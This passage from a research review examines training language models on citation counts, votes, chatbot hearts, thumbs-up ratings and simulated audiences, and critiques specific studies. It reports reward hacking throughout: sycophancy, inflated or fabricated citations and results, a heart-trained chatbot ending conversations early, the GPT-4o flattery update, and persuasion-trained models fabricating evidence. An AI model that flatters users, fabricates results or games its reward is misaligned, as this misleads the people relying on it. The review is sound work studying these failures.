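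The second concerns a standard remedy, collecting new preferences on the model's latest outputs and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that this reduced overoptimisation, although most of the benefit came in the first three rounds and a little overoptimisation remained after four. A developer who relies on counts can't easily do this, because nobody has voted on or cited what the model has just written. New votes might take days, and new citations would take years.

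All these experiments probably understate the problem for endorsement metrics. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the labels were correct by definition, so the only gap was between the reward model and the labels. They acknowledge that their results don't cover a second gap, between the labels and what people want. With endorsement counts, that second gap contains everything in $B$. A larger reward model trained on more pairs would predict counts better, but it would learn the predictable parts of $B$ along with $V$.

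### Predicted distortions

Training is likely to distort a model's writing when a feature of the text raises counts for reasons other than endorsement and is easy for the model to produce. The evidence on why people cite, vote and share suggests six candidates. These are predictions, and an increase in one of these features after training might be justified. The most useful tests therefore change only the suspect feature and check whether the reward model's preference matches that of people who judge the content carefully.

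A model trained on citations will probably come to favour fashionable topics. Papers on crowded topics have more chances to be cited because more people are writing papers that might cite them. Matching papers by subcategory and date removes some of this advantage, but a subcategory can contain both a crowded topic and a quiet one. If a model kept proposing work on a topic that was popular in the period its training data covers but that specialists have since abandoned, that would be strong evidence that it favours fashionable topics. A preference for currently popular topics would be weaker evidence, since some topics are popular because they are important.

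Training a model on shares, and probably on votes, should make it more provocative, because anger makes people react. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that critics have blamed click-maximising recommendation algorithms for promoting anger and polarisation. Researchers could test this by asking a model to argue for the same position before and after training and having readers rate the anger in each version. If readers reacted more to the later version but said they wanted to see less like it, the model would have learned to provoke them.

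Training a model on upvotes should make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with its audience, because many people upvote what they already believe. A reward model that can identify which forum a comment is for can learn what that forum's members like to hear. Suppose a model trained with it answers the same factual question about rent control for a forum of landlords and a forum of tenants. Using different examples or a different tone would be ordinary tact, but giving different facts would be sycophancy, especially if the difference grew during training.

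Inflated claims likely arise because surprising findings seem to attract citations and tentative wording goes with lower scores on Reddit. Overstating a result doesn't lower the policy model's reward unless the reward model can detect that the claim is false. To test for inflation, researchers could give the policy model a fixed set of results, ask for an abstract, and compare its claims with the data. For votes, they could check whether statements the model presents as certain turn out to be true less often than before training.

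Marks of authority such as technical vocabulary, expensive methods and long reference lists go with high counts partly because prestigious authors use them. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model with a reward for legal answers that had more case citations, more legal jargon and more words. On 320 yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The reward favoured answers longer than the length limit allowed, so responses ran up to the limit and were cut off before the verdict at the end.

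Sahoo and Shenk rewarded these features directly, so their experiment doesn't show that a reward model trained on counts would learn to favour them. A direct test would add jargon and irrelevant references to an abstract without changing its content. If the reward model's score rose, and the trained policy model also added more jargon and irrelevant references, the prediction would be right.

Minority views will probably be lost even if every vote is sincere, because training can turn a 60–40 split among people into a model that gives the majority's answer almost every time. To test this, researchers could ask a model the same contested question several hundred times, before and after training, and compare its answers with a survey of the people whose votes trained it. On a factual question, converging on one answer may be an improvement, so the test should use questions on which informed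 people still disagree. It should also measure opinions separately from style, since a model's answers can follow the same template but express different views, or the reverse.

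## Models trained on citation counts

Tong and colleagues trained two language models on citation counts. Scientific Judge is a reward model that predicts which of two papers has more citations. Scientific Thinker is a policy model that learns to propose research ideas the judge expects to be highly cited. They posted the work in March 2026, and the revised version uses citation data up to July 2026. (They call their method "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A different method for Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X, also goes by "community feedback".)

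They conclude that AI can learn "scientific taste", the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They have strong evidence that their judge can predict citations, but much weaker evidence that the second model proposes better ideas, because only language models have compared the ideas and nobody has carried one out.

### How the judge learns

The judge learns from the 720,341 matched pairs described earlier. All the papers in them appeared by the end of 2024, and a paper can be in several pairs.

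For each pair, the judge receives the two papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates and has to pick the one with more citations. It writes out some reasoning and ends with A or B. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. During training the judge answers each question eight times, and the training algorithm makes the answers that earned more than the average of the eight more likely. If three answers are right, the reasoning in those three becomes more likely and the reasoning in the other five less likely. If all eight are right, they all earn the average reward, so the model learns nothing from the pair.

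The prompt doesn't mention quality or taste. Whatever the judge learns about quality, it learns because quality helps to predict citations.

### What the judge can predict

Tong and colleagues gave the judge every test pair twice, reversing the order of the papers the second time, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Guessing at random would therefore score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score 0%. Their smallest model scored about 5% before training and 61.9% after. Much of that gain probably came from learning to ignore the order of the papers.

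The best judge started as a model with 30 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on five tests.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention scores | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
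| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. A difference of about one point on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance. Large models already seem to have most of the information needed to predict citations, and training on the counts brought a smaller model up to their level.

Some of this knowledge may be memorized. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge compared two papers from 2018, one of which introduced the software library Open3D. Its reasoning included the claim that Open3D had over 10,000 citations on Google Scholar. Whether or not that figure is correct, a model that recalls a citation count can answer without judging the paper.

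The test on 2025 papers deals with this problem well. Some of the models that Tong and colleagues trained came out in 2024, before any of these papers existed, and they improved too. The 30-billion-parameter model came out in July 2025, so the team also tested it on 194 pairs of papers from September to December of that year, whose outcomes it can't have memorized. Its accuracy on those pairs rose from 69.6% to 81.4%.

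However, the 2025 papers had only about 7 to 19 months to collect citations. Tong and colleagues want to predict a paper's lifetime total, but an early count is a better measure of what a field is excited about now than of that total. They acknowledge that some papers with high potential get few citations at first.

The test pairs are also easier than the training pairs. In the main test, one paper had to have at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. A pair with 64 and 32 citations qualifies, whereas the training data includes pairs as close as 20 and 12. The judge's 82.7% accuracy was measured on these wider gaps, so its accuracy on closer pairs is probably lower.

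A judge trained only on computer science also got better at predicting citations in physics (from 64.4% to 70.9%) and mathematics (from 79.9% to 83.3%). This suggests that highly cited papers in different fields share something that shows up in their abstracts. The shared feature might be good ideas, but papers that offer a reusable tool might also collect citations in every field.

### Quality or attention

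The best evidence that the judge can detect quality is its success at predicting peer-review scores from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers rate a submission before it has had much time to collect citations, so their scores can't simply reflect its citation count.

But this test is easy too. Tong and colleagues dropped submissions whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed, then kept only the top and bottom tenth by rating. The papers in a typical pair were 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale. One pair consisted of a theoretical paper on neural networks, which its reviewers gave 10, and a paper on building a list of emotional words in Amharic, which got 0. If the judge's scores and the reviewers' ratings were normally distributed, a correlation of about 0.45 between them would be enough for the judge to get 89% of such pairs right.

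Tong and colleagues also seem to have changed the question. The judge's printed answer for the Amharic pair discusses which paper ICLR was more likely to accept, and doesn't mention citations. If the other pairs used the same question, the test shows that citation training made the judge better at a related task, but not that the papers it predicts will be cited are the ones reviewers admire.

The attention scores come from Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research in news, social media, blogs, patents and policy documents. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure attention, not scientific quality. Good papers get noticed, so a judge that recognised quality should do fairly well on them, but a judge that recognised only what attracts attention would do at least as well. It would also get many of the ICLR pairs right, because reviewers can be drawn to the same topics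 as everyone else.

A better test would use papers on which reviewers and the public disagree. If the judge usually agreed with the reviewers when they liked a paper that few people noticed, that would support the quality reading. None of the tests in the table does this.

Some of the judge's written reasoning points towards attention. In one pair from 2025, it correctly picked Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper about extracting structured information from text. It described the Gemini report as a product announcement and gave "brand power" as a reason for its choice. In another, it correctly picked a report on a high-scoring language model over a paper with formally verified proofs. Tong and colleagues praise the judge for tracking community relevance "rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". That is good advice for predicting citations, but a strange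 description of taste. (The reasoning a model writes may not be what determines its answer, and these are only a few examples.)

One test pair compared a new machine learning benchmark with an overview of YOLOv11, an existing system for detecting objects in images. The judge wrongly picked the benchmark, reasoning that new methods and benchmarks get more citations than a review of someone else's model, but the overview had more. Many researchers would probably agree that the benchmark was the bigger contribution, but an answer like this earns no reward in training.

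A model can predict citations accurately without judging a paper's argument. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) predicted the citation impact of 998 quantum physics papers from six other measures, including the breadth of the references, the journal's prestige and the size of the team. Their statistical model explained about 74% of the variation, though this figure is somewhat inflated because one of the six measures is partly calculated from citations. Their benchmark scores papers for "taste" with an index that gives 55% of its weight to citations, journal prestige, and the size and internationality of the team, so a model can do well largely by predicting prestige and popularity.

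Even perfect prediction would leave the question open, since the paper with more citations isn't always the one with more endorsement.

### Papers by the same author

Tong and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest explanations based on prestige. They collected 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and had appeared in the same quarter and subcategories. They also built 245 pairs of papers on similar topics, using a model that compares the meaning of abstracts. On both sets, training improved the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points.

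This is good evidence that the judge does more than recognise famous laboratories. The author test also removes much of the advantage of a well-known name, although the professor's co-authors can differ between the two papers.

Neither test removes cumulative advantage. If a professor posts two equally good papers and one has a catchier title, that paper may gain an early lead in citations that then grows. A judge that has learned which titles are catchy will correctly pick the more cited paper, so leads that start from surface appeal raise its accuracy. Leads that start from luck lower it, because the text contains no clue and the judge can only guess.

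### From predictions to proposals

Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It wrote eight proposals for each of 4,000 such papers, and the judge compared every pair, which made 28 comparisons per paper. The more of its seven comparisons a proposal won, the more reward it received and the more likely the model became to produce it. Comparing proposals avoids having to score each one on its own, which is difficult when there is no correct answer to check it against.

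For these comparisons, Tong and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter judge that had scored 77.3% on the main test. Its accuracy on the proposals is unknown. Eight proposals that one model wrote as follow-ups to the same paper are presumably much more alike than two papers whose citation counts differ by a factor of two, so many of the 28 verdicts may be close to guesses.

Tong and colleagues also used a tiny drift penalty, with $\beta$ set to 0.001. If an idea that wins every comparison scores 1 and an idea that loses them all scores 0, a divergence of 20 from the original model would subtract only 0.02. The main limit on overoptimisation was probably the short training, a single pass through the 4,000 papers.

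Tong and colleagues then compared the larger of their two policy models, which has 30 billion parameters, with its untrained version on 200 further papers. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on each pair of ideas. The trained model won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers were published after the training period.

To find out how much of this came from citations, they repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citation counts.

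| Judge used as the reward | Judge's accuracy on citations | Wins against the untrained policy model | Wins with later starting papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained on citations | 77.3% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Not trained on citations | 58.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

An even contest would give 50%, so most of the improvement appeared without any citation training. The counts still seem to have helped, since under the Bradley-Terry formula these results imply that the policy model trained with the citation judge would beat the other one about 62% of the time, or 67% with the later papers. Both figures show a real advantage, but they are well below 81.5%.

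The untrained judge did surprisingly well as a reward, given how poor it was at predicting citations. One explanation is that even a weak judge can tell a vague proposal from a clear one. Another is that training against any language model teaches a policy model to write what language models rate highly. The three evaluators' scores can't show which explanation is right, because the evaluators are language models too.

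The trained policy model also averaged a 54.2% win rate against the three evaluator models, up from 30.3% before training. It beat GPT-5.2 61.0% of the time and GLM-5 58.5% of the time, but beat Gemini 3 Pro only 43.0% of the time.

### How the ideas changed

Tong and colleagues print three examples of ideas from before and after training.

| Subject of the starting paper | Idea before training | Idea after training |
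|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's answers | Make the answers more varied before reinforcement learning begins | Reward unusual but promising answers during reinforcement learning |
| A model that reasons about finance | Notice missing figures and ask for them | Keep adapting to live market data |
| A mathematical agent that runs computer code | Divide problems among several specialised agents | Teach one agent to use new tools from a few examples |

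All three evaluators preferred the later idea every time. They often argued that it was easier to adopt or useful to more people, which are sensible reasons to expect citations and fairly good reasons to value an idea. But Gemini 3 Pro also called the first of the later ideas "better-branded". GLM-5 favoured the live-market idea partly because it fitted current research trends, though a bank might well have more use for a model that notices when a revenue figure is missing. These comments fit the prediction that a model trained on citations will favour fashionable topics.

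All six abstracts report successful experiments that nobody ran. Citation training didn't cause this, since the untrained model did it too and the prompt asked for a typical academic abstract. But the reward can't correct it. The abstract for the live-market idea claims fewer reasoning errors than existing models at a lower cost, and it would earn the same reward even if the method didn't work.

### Language models as evaluators

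The evaluators were asked which of two papers has the higher citation count, the same question the judge had answered during training. The 81.5% therefore means that language models expect the trained model's ideas to get more citations, and it doesn't separately measure whether the ideas are good.

Tong and colleagues defend the evaluators by citing the 84.4% accuracy of their majority vote on pairs of real papers. This is a reasonable check, but those papers described work that people had done. A policy model trained to get high scores from a judge may write abstracts unlike those of any real paper, and the evaluators' accuracy on such abstracts is unknown.

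Three votes may also be weaker evidence than they appear, because if the evaluators have similar tastes, the second and third add little to the first. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave language models from several companies the same sets of real papers, hid details such as the authors' status, and limited how many papers each model could cite. The models tended to prefer the same papers, and the papers' titles and abstracts could predict which ones. Experts who saw the same sets showed no detectable sign of this preference. Even the best mixture of models kept more than half of this excess preference. The experiment covered a single topic and asked a different question from the one Tong and colleagues' evaluators answered.

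The shared preference could also affect future training data. If researchers let language models choose more of their references, a judge trained on the resulting citation counts would score well partly by predicting which papers other models choose.

### Ideas for a fixed research goal

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026), Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan criticise Tong and colleagues for comparing papers with different aims. If one paper is about chatbots and the other about databases, a judge can succeed by favouring the more popular topic. It can also learn from how authors phrase their results.

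For their own system, they used a language model to extract the goal and the idea separately from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They then divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the papers into five classes, from almost none to at least 40 citations a year. Their reward model takes a goal and an idea and predicts the class. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, and 90.6% of its predictions were within one class of the correct one.

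Leaving out the results is a clear improvement because it stops the reward model from learning that impressive results attract citations. Fixing the goal also helps during the later training, when the policy model writes four ideas for the same goal. Training compares their rewards only with one another, so any advantage they share from a popular goal cancels out.

But each paper supplies only one idea for its goal, so the reward model doesn't learn from rival ideas for the same goal with different citation counts, a comparison that Kale and colleagues say is missing from the earlier work. It can still learn that some kinds of idea are popular, such as those that use a fashionable technique.

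Three OpenAI models evaluated the trained policy model. Each was given a research goal, the idea from the real paper and a generated idea, and was asked whether the generated idea was impactful by comparison. The table gives the share of about 7,500 generated ideas that each evaluator accepted.

| Evaluator | Original model | After imitating real papers' ideas | After training on predicted citations |
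|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators accepted the most ideas from the model trained on predicted citations, so we can be fairly confident that this training raised the acceptance rate. The size of the increase means little, because one evaluator accepted four fifths of the ideas and another accepted only one fifth of the same ones. The headline figure of 51.7% therefore depends heavily on which evaluators took part.

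One printed example concerns detecting fake faces in images from several kinds of camera. The original model described an ordinary design in general terms. After training on predicted citations, the policy model proposed something more specific, with a named architecture and five further components, each with an acronym. It also claimed state-of-the-art results on two datasets, although nobody had built the system. Kale and colleagues had tried to remove results from the training data, but the policy model wrote some anyway. Kale and colleagues present this output as an improvement because it is concrete and detailed. It may be, but one example isn't enough to tell whether the detail is good engineering or just looks like it.

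### Comparisons with people

Nobody seems to have asked scientists to judge the ideas from either project. Kale and colleagues mention earlier human evaluations, by Si and others, that found a gap between how good machine-generated ideas seem and how useful they are in practice. Neither project's language-model evaluators could detect such a gap.

The nearest human comparison comes from Gong, Li and Zhou (2026). In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, they train models on where a paper appeared instead of on its citations. The model reads a short description of a research question and predicts which of four tiers of journal published the work. The researchers object that citations take years to accumulate, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and aren't visible to reviewers deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing.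 The test with matched authors answers part of this objection.

In management research, the best model correctly predicted the tier of the journal that published an idea 59.2% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. The majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time. This doesn't show that the model has better taste than the editors, because answers were scored against the journal's tier, not the quality of the idea. An editor who saw promise in an idea that ended up in a minor journal would be marked wrong.

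The editors also barely agreed with one another, and each description had only about three expert ratings, so a majority vote could not correct many individual errors. A journal's decision has an advantage over citations because it comes from people who read the paper in order to judge it. But journal tiers aren't fully independent of citations, since Gong and colleagues checked their ranking of journals partly against citation statistics in seven of the eight fields they studied.

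### Text that looks well referenced

If reward models favour answers that look scholarly, they may teach models to add references whether or not they exist. Naboulsi (2026) tested part of this idea in November in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Here the citations are references in a model's own answers, not counts of how often others cite a paper.

Naboulsi asked 12 openly available models 900 questions about law, science and medicine, some of which had no real source to cite. Three were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and the other nine were later versions of them. When Naboulsi asked for citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in the later versions. In the base models it fell from 9% to under 1%, but they seldom cited anything. Asking only for a longer answer had a much smaller effect on the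 later versions, so length alone doesn't explain the rise.

In a separate experiment on what a careless reward would favour, Naboulsi built a simple preference model that received only surface features of an answer's citations: their number, whether their format was correct, and how plausible the authors and journals looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. Given an answer from a base model and one from its later version, it preferred the later version's answer 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance. So the preference model rewarded having more references, and their plausibility added almost nothing.

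Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven". The models may have fabricated sources only because the prompt told them to provide some. The preference model was also built for the experiment, so it shows that an unchecked reward could favour longer reference lists, but not that any developer's reward model does. To establish the cause, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with a reward that checks whether references exist and once with one that doesn't.

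## Models trained on votes, reactions and audience choices

Reactions arrive much faster than citations, so developers can check whether training on them worked. A company can train a chatbot to earn more heart reactions, release it to some of its users and count the hearts a week later. Two of the four cases below involve real users. The third relies on old Reddit scores, and the fourth on a simulated audience.

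Most upvotes on Reddit come from bystanders to the conversation, whereas a heart or thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply comes from the person the model is talking to.

### Reddit scores

Scott and Roberts trained a reward model on about 360,000 Reddit comments. Given the original post, the comment above and some competing replies, the model estimates the chance that a new reply will succeed. Of the four signals, this is the closest to a public endorsement, because a Reddit score is a public total of many people's votes. But their 40% rule weakens this link. Every Reddit comment starts with one point, so a reply to a two-point comment succeeds without any upvotes.

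The reward model classified 70.8% of unseen comments correctly. Scott and Roberts then used it to train two versions of each of six models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. This training used ordinary chatbot conversations, with no Reddit text, for one version and Reddit conversations for the other.

The training was meant to teach the models to "read the room", and humour was one of the tests. All six models got slightly better at recognising jokes under both kinds of training. The largest gain was from 0.498 to 0.527, and no model scored above 0.535. If half of the test items were jokes, as in the benchmark's usual form, random guessing would score 0.5.

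The effects on truthfulness were larger. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. In the table, a score closer to zero is better.

| Model | Before training | After training on ordinary chat | After training on Reddit conversations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Falcon-1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
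| Pythia-70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

The abstract's claim that factuality fell "across all conditions" is true of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but not of TruthfulQA. On MMLU, every model's score fell slightly, by 3 points at most. On TruthfulQA, all six models got worse after training on ordinary chat, but after training on Reddit conversations three got worse and three got better. The improvements are hard to interpret because Pythia-70M and Pythia-1B, which is about 14 times the size, ended up with almost exactly the same score. They may have degenerated into producing similar text instead of becoming more truthful.

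Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself conflicts with accuracy, since models that were never trained on Reddit text got worse too. This is plausible because readers are likely to upvote a comment that repeats what most of them already believe, whether or not it is true. The small drops in MMLU scores also suggest that the decline wasn't simply due to lost knowledge.

But the experiment has no control that would isolate the effect of the votes. Scott and Roberts could have trained the same models on the same chats with a reward model that had learned from shuffled labels. If truthfulness had fallen just as far, the votes would not be the cause. Imitating Reddit text may also have made the Reddit-trained versions less truthful, since *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that it lowers TruthfulQA scores even with no reward for votes.

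Scott and Roberts built a second reward model whose inputs included each comment's subreddit and posting time. It predicted success better, with an F1 score (which combines missed successes and false alarms) of 0.752, compared with 0.717 for the first. When they tried it on two language models, Falcon-1B did worse than with the first reward model on all four reported tests: humour, stereotypes, toxicity and sycophancy. Pythia-1B did worse on humour and stereotypes but better on toxicity and sycophancy.

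Their explanation is that the subreddit and the time help to predict a score whatever the reply says, so the second reward model could rely less on the reply's content. The reward model may also have been judging unfamiliar input, since ordinary chats don't have a subreddit. Two models are too few to show that better predictions usually make worse rewards. But the Falcon result does show that a model can predict held-out votes more accurately and still provide a worse reward, which matters because developers would naturally check that accuracy first.

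### Hearts on a chatbot's messages

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to react with a heart, and they do this for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts.

Hearts in private chats are better data than public endorsements in one respect, because users can't see how many hearts other people gave, so cumulative advantage can't affect the count. But a heart often has little to do with whether a view is right. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use one to end a conversation warmly. The researchers chose hearts mainly because new users who gave them were more likely to be active a week later.

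They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three had rewards for helpfulness and safety, and they differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Small weight | Large weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
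| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280, and the evidence for it is strong. The smaller increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

Only differences between reward scores are meaningful, so the helpfulness losses of 4% and 16% that Han and colleagues report mean little as percentages. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the larger loss, a difference of 0.25, means that a rater would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. With the small weight, a rater would prefer the original's answer about 52% of the time. Both the losses and the gain in hearts are modest.

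The model with the large weight also began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it replied "Bye! Take care" and said goodbye again after each of the user's next four messages. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. When a user said they were having a bad day, the original model asked what was on their mind. The reward model preferred a reply that left out this question and offered encouragement and a list of resources.

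This is a clear case of causal Goodhart. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart because people give hearts when a pleasant conversation ends, but saying goodbye earlier doesn't make the conversation pleasant.

The goodbyes probably earned few of the extra hearts. Even if every added "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, their rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would increase the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something less conspicuous. Han and colleagues think it was mainly tone, since the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It is harder to say whether this was an improvement. People may well like a warmer chatbot, but the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

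The reward model was accurate, so it doesn't explain what went wrong. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts, and hearts did rise when the team trained on it. The problem was that hearts didn't reliably measure whether a conversation was good, whereas in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the reward model didn't reliably match its labels.

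Meta's later work was more cautious. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user would continue the conversation, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. People often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions. People also give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot tends to be flattering them. The share of positive reactions also varies between uses, such as romantic role-play, so a predictor can succeed by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the reply.

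Nie and colleagues kept two of the predictors, for thumbs-up and for continuing, but only to help choose which replies the model should imitate. Their main reward came from trained annotators. Even so, the twelfth version went wrong. The reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, yet a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. (Their goal throughout was engagement, so a successful version is one that people use more, which need not be one they would endorse.)

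### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

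OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal sometimes favoured agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

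This account is credible, partly because it's unflattering to the company, but it's an early assessment and gives no measurements. OpenAI didn't report training the same model with and without the thumbs signal. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of training, so the update apparently used it in a new way. User approval probably contributed to the sycophancy, but we can't say how much.

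The failure of the company's checks is better documented. Before the launch, a small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, and it launched the model on the strength of the users' response. It had measured that response by thumbs-up rates, direct comparisons and patterns of use. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs-up will do well in a trial that counts them. The trial was therefore a poor way to find out whether users were right to approve of the model.

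OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more.

Later evidence from another chatbot supports the suspicion about thumbs-up ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave people with distorted beliefs, or in which people handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who sent messages that Claude had written for them later regretted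 it, saying things like "it wasn't me", but any thumbs-up given before such regret stays in the data.

Sharma and colleagues point out that people may sometimes really want to defer to a chatbot. Their data also come only from people who chose to leave a rating.

A thumbs-up in a chatbot is less like a public endorsement than an upvote is, because the person who presses it is often judging an answer about themselves. Reddit voters judge an answer about somebody else, so they can be blunt. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 models with human advisers, drawing much of the human advice from highly voted Reddit answers. On general questions about personal problems, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than people did. They also endorsed many actions in cases from "Am I the Asshole" where the forum had decided that the poster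 was in the wrong. Developers train models in many ways, so this doesn't show that thumbs-up buttons made the models agreeable, but it suggests that a model trained on bystanders' votes might flatter its users less than one trained on the users' own reactions.

### Simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a language model as the audience. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each character chose between two versions. For the social media posts, it chose the one it would "like".

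El and Zou's simplest training method used no reward model. The policy model wrote two versions, and they trained it to imitate the one most of the characters preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the reasons the characters gave.

This signal is the furthest from a public endorsement, because no person approved of anything. El and Zou's results mainly show what a model learns when its audience can't check what it writes. The characters saw only the two posts, not the news article, so they could notice an invented fact only if they already knew it was false.

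In the best-known result, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The gain means that the trained Qwen model's posts won 57.5% of their contests against the untrained model's posts, compared with 50% for an even match. The share of its posts flagged as disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. That is a real increase, but from a low base. With the same method, Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also won more contests than before.

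"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what El and Zou measured. Their test flags any figure that isn't in the source. In one example, the article said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote 80. Its instructions were to stay faithful to the facts, so this is a failure, but the test counts a rounded number the same as a made-up attack. It would also miss a false claim that contained no numbers.

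The results for sales and elections were more consistent across the two models. Misleading sales pitches and unsupported figures in campaign statements became more common for both. The misleading pitches remained rare, rising from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen with the simpler method, and from 2.28% to 2.41% for Llama. When El and Zou repeated the work with characters defined only by traits such as age, education and income, misleading pitches and populist language again increased on average, but unsupported figures in campaign statements did not.

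El and Zou checked only the sales task with people, not the posts or the campaign statements. Participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original model's 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The match is encouraging, but the 925 choices came from 38 people comparing the same 49 pairs of pitches, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent choices. The check also shows only that people preferred the trained model's pitches, since nobody asked them whether the pitches were honest.

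A newer experiment in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. It used records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A policy model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince another model, playing a juror, of the defendant's guilt. The prosecutor was supposed to use only evidence from a fixed list, which makes fabrication fairly easy to detect. Its reward was essentially the change in the juror's estimate of the chance of conviction.

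The smaller of the two main models moved the estimate of a juror who started at 10% by 49 points before training and by 86 points after 100 training steps. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training also increased fabrications when the model played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles it hadn't trained in.

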